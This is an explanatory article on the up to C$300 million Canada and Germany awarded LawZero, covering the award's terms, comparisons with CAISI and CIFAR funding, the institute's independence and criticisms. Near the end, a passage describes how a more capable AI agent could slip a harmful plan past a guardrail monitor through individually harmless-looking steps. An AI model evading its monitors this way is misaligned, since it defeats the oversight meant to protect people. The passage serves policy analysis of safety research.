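| February 2026 | Canada, in a letter of intent | No sum announced |
| September 2026 | Canada | C$150 million |
| September 2026 | Germany | €100 million |

### From a letter of intent to C$300 million

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said at an event in New Delhi in February 2026 that the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that LawZero could not yet say how much it was seeking. An unnamed source put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million, according to The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, a summary of press coverage.

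Germany also became involved that month. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reported that ministers from both countries had discussed working with LawZero, and that their declaration named safe-by-design AI as a possible area of cooperation.

Bengio argued for this kind of partnership before the Senate committee on 12 March. He said Canada probably could not afford to develop safe advanced AI alone and should share the cost with "like-minded countries". When a senator asked whether he meant laws, he said he was talking more about investment in research and development. He was open about his own interest and described LawZero as his contribution to this effort, but he was also a scientific adviser recommending a policy from which his institute stood to benefit.

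Ramadori told Patriquin in July that he was seeking federal money for growth and computing. On 16 September Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, announced the award with Bengio at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal.

### The terms of the award

The size of the award is a little uncertain. *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) gives the contributions as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, valued Germany's share at more than C$160 million, which would bring the total slightly above the C$300 million in LawZero's announcement. Rounding or exchange rates could explain the difference. LawZero also wrote "up to" C$300 million, whereas BetaKit reported that it had "secured" the whole amount.

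Neither government seems to have published its agreement with LawZero, and the announcement leaves out most of the terms.

| Term | In LawZero's announcement | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paying departments | Not named | ISED in Canada and the digital ministry in Germany |
| Period | Not given | Several years |
| Legal form | Not given | A grant or contribution agreement |
| Conditions | Not given | Payment in stages, with some spending in each country |
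| Government say in decisions | No government seat mentioned | Reporting duties, but no seat on the board |
| Competition | Not mentioned | None |

The answers in the last column are guesses. The announcement quotes both Solomon and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, which suggests that the funding comes from ISED. Joly is also responsible for the federal development agency for Quebec, which could pay part of the Canadian share.

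LawZero is a non-profit, so the government cannot have bought shares in it, although Solomon called the award an investment. A purchase contract is also unlikely, because LawZero does not yet have a product. Canada may have used a contribution agreement, as it did with CIFAR. Such agreements require the recipient to account for its spending and report on agreed work. ISED keeps a public record of them, so the dates and maximum payment may eventually appear there.

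The words "up to" suggest the governments could pay less than the full amount. The governments might release money as LawZero hires people and buys equipment, or after it reaches technical milestones. Paying costs as they arise would protect taxpayers from waste, and milestones would also protect them from continuing to fund a failed idea.

There is no sign of an open competition. Canada signed its letter of intent seven months before the award, and both governments had named LawZero in connection with their declaration by then. The UK published its reasons for choosing Mila without competition to staff the International AI Safety Report, though that contract was worth less than a hundredth of what Canada promised LawZero. The British rules covered a purchase of services, so Canada may have had no equivalent duty to explain a grant, but its ministers could have published their reasons voluntarily.

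### What the money will buy

LawZero plans to use the money to expand its research team, open a Berlin office and get more computing power. Ramadori told Patriquin that he could see the staff growing from 40 to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300.

LawZero has not published a budget. As a rough estimate, if each employee cost C$200,000 a year, including overheads, 100 people would cost C$20 million a year and 300 would cost C$60 million. With 300 employees, the full C$300 million would last five years and leave nothing for computers. LawZero will therefore have to grow slowly, keep its computing costs down or raise more money.

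Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will provide the computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero describes as dedicated and "sovereign". Bengio told the senators that ownership matters because the US government can obtain data from American companies on national security grounds, even if the data centres are in Canada. Using Canadian suppliers reduces that risk, although the advanced chips will almost certainly come from an American designer such as Nvidia.

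Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported that only part of the infrastructure would be in Canada. LawZero has not said where the rest would go. Germany is an obvious possibility, since it is paying slightly more than half. An office in Berlin would help LawZero recruit in Europe but would split a small team between two continents as it tried to build a single system.

### How the award compares with other Canadian funding

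The table sets Canada's share of the award beside the federal money for CAISI and CIFAR's safety programme.

| Federal money for AI safety | Amount | LawZero's C$150 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's first budget | C$50 million | 3 |
| CIFAR's programme, part of that budget | C$27 million | 5.6 |
| CIFAR's 24 awards to March 2026 | About C$4.4 million | 34 |
| Bengio's Catalyst Grant from CIFAR | C$100,000 | 1,500 |

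If the government's June 2026 promise of another C$50 million for CAISI is new money, Canada has promised LawZero 1.5 times as much as CAISI. These ratios compare totals, and LawZero's C$150 million is a maximum with no published time limit. If Canada spread it over five years, as it did with CAISI's first budget, LawZero would receive C$30 million a year, compared with C$10 million for CAISI.

Unlike most of CIFAR's grant holders, LawZero also has to pay full salaries and buy its own computing power. Its whole award equals about 15 per cent of the C$2 billion that Canada set aside for computing infrastructure in 2024.

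The opportunity cost is still large. C$150 million would pay for all 143 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs for around nine years at the average award in the latest round, although most of those professors do not work on safety.

### Does non-profit status protect LawZero?

LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Non-profit status protects it more from the market than from governments, because it has no shareholders who could demand profits or sell it to a larger company.

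But LawZero needs capital, and raising it can change a non-profit. OpenAI began as one in 2015 and created a for-profit arm four years later, largely to pay for computing. LawZero has found public money instead, but it also plans to develop products to sell, possibly with companies such as Cohere. Ramadori told Patriquin that his staff would open champagne if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That is the right attitude for a safety organisation, though it will be harder to maintain if sales ever cover a large share of the wages.

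Non-profit status offers much less protection against governments. LawZero had reported US$35 million from donors by August 2025, a little under C$50 million. If Canada and Germany pay in full, they will have supplied about six-sevenths of the combined total. Funders that important can have influence without a seat on the board. Once LawZero has hired hundreds of people and signed computing contracts, it will find it hard to refuse a request from a ministry that controls the next payment.

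Governments are more likely to influence LawZero's direction than to dictate its findings. The ministers justified the award partly by the need for sovereign AI. Bengio told the senators that Canada and its partners could develop safe technology able to compete with large American and Chinese models. A tool that checks other companies' agents would do little to meet that goal compared with a complete model. If ministers pressed for a complete model, LawZero would enter the kind of competition that Bengio blames for making other developers careless.

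Canada's planned investment in Cohere could create a less obvious problem, because LawZero sees the company as a possible partner. A LawZero researcher who found a serious flaw in a Cohere model would embarrass both the company and the Canadian government, a major funder of LawZero. There is no evidence that anyone would suppress such a finding, but staff might be slower to look for one.

There has been no public evidence of interference. A week after the announcement, Bengio called for government licensing of advanced AI in his speech to the UN Security Council. But this was an easy test of his independence. TVN24 reported that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had called for a global body to oversee the AI industry two days before the award. It would be stronger evidence of his independence if Bengio publicly opposed a major Canadian or German policy while LawZero was waiting for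 a payment.

Having two government funders should help, because one could withdraw without immediately closing the institute. LawZero also has an independent board, chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. None of the board or advisory council members named in the September announcement represents the Canadian or German government, but Pisano runs Mila, which depends partly on federal money.

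Publishing the agreements would reassure outsiders more than LawZero's non-profit status does. They could then see whether LawZero needs permission to publish its results, who owns its inventions and whether either government gets early access to them. Until the terms are public, LawZero's claim to be insulated from governments is mostly a statement of intent.

### The case against funding one institute

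Few critics seem to have objected publicly to the award, but there are good reasons to question it. The most obvious is that LawZero relies on Bengio. He chose the scientific approach, his reputation attracted the first donors, and it is hard to imagine two governments promising this much to a 40-person institute led by someone unknown. He also holds several other posts. If he fell ill or lost interest, LawZero would lose its scientific director and much of its appeal to funders.

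Ramadori's appointment makes LawZero somewhat less dependent on Bengio, because Ramadori can manage the organisation and raise money without him. A larger budget should also attract senior researchers who could take over the science. LawZero will be more secure if some of them become well known for work on Scientist AI that Bengio did not lead.

Critics could also object that Canada is putting too much money into one idea. With C$150 million, CIFAR could have given 100 teams C$1.5 million each, and the failure of any one team would have mattered little. The best reply is that grants of that size can't test an approach that needs many engineers and large computers.

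Bengio told the senators that companies neglect this approach because they are racing one another. That is plausible, but companies can also neglect an approach because most experts doubt it will work. They would have a strong commercial reason to build a reliable guardrail if they thought they could. Patriquin reported that major insurers had balked at covering losses caused by AI, and cited a forecast that the market for products that manage AI risks would reach US$21 billion by 2035. The case for public money is stronger if LawZero has to share its results widely, a condition that a private investor would be less likely to accept.

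An open competition would have shown whether another team had a better plan or a lower price. But it would have taken time, and perhaps no other Canadian non-profit could have used C$150 million well. Canada and Germany could have gained most of the benefits of a competition by asking independent scientists to review LawZero's plan before the award and again before each large payment. They may have done so, but no such review is public.

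The hardest question is how likely LawZero is to succeed technically. It first has to find enough reliable statements to train on. "Humans breathe oxygen" is easy to check, but a guardrail has to judge whether a piece of code is dangerous, and even specialists may disagree about that. The guardrail also has to understand the agent it is monitoring. If the agent knows much more about hacking than Scientist AI does, it could carry out a harmful plan through steps that each look harmless.

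Even an imperfect guardrail could be valuable if it makes different mistakes from existing ones. Suppose a company's own monitor misses one harmful action in ten, and Scientist AI also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful action in 100 will get past both, but if they miss the same actions, adding Scientist AI will change almost nothing. The possibility that their mistakes differ is the best technical reason to fund an unusual approach instead of another version of what companies already do, and researchers could test it on a small scale before LawZero spends most of the money.

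Success would also depend on companies choosing to use the guardrail, because no law requires them to. Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that people trust bridges because of the engineers, inspectors and professional bodies behind them, not because they trust the concrete. He was not criticising LawZero, but his comparison suggests that Canada also needs an inspector with enough staff and legal power to check AI products. CAISI lacks that legal power. Bengio told the senators that Canada needed both regulation and research.

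On balance, the award is a reasonable gamble, because C$150 million is less than a tenth of what Canada may invest in Cohere and a working guardrail would be useful far beyond Canada. The process is harder to defend, because ministers chose one institute without a visible competition and have not published how they will judge its success.

An outside body should test any guardrail that LawZero produces. CAISI would be an awkward choice because its own minister announced LawZero's funding. UK AISI has more technical staff and no money in LawZero, but Bengio sits on UK AISI's advisory board, so he would need to stay out of the evaluation.
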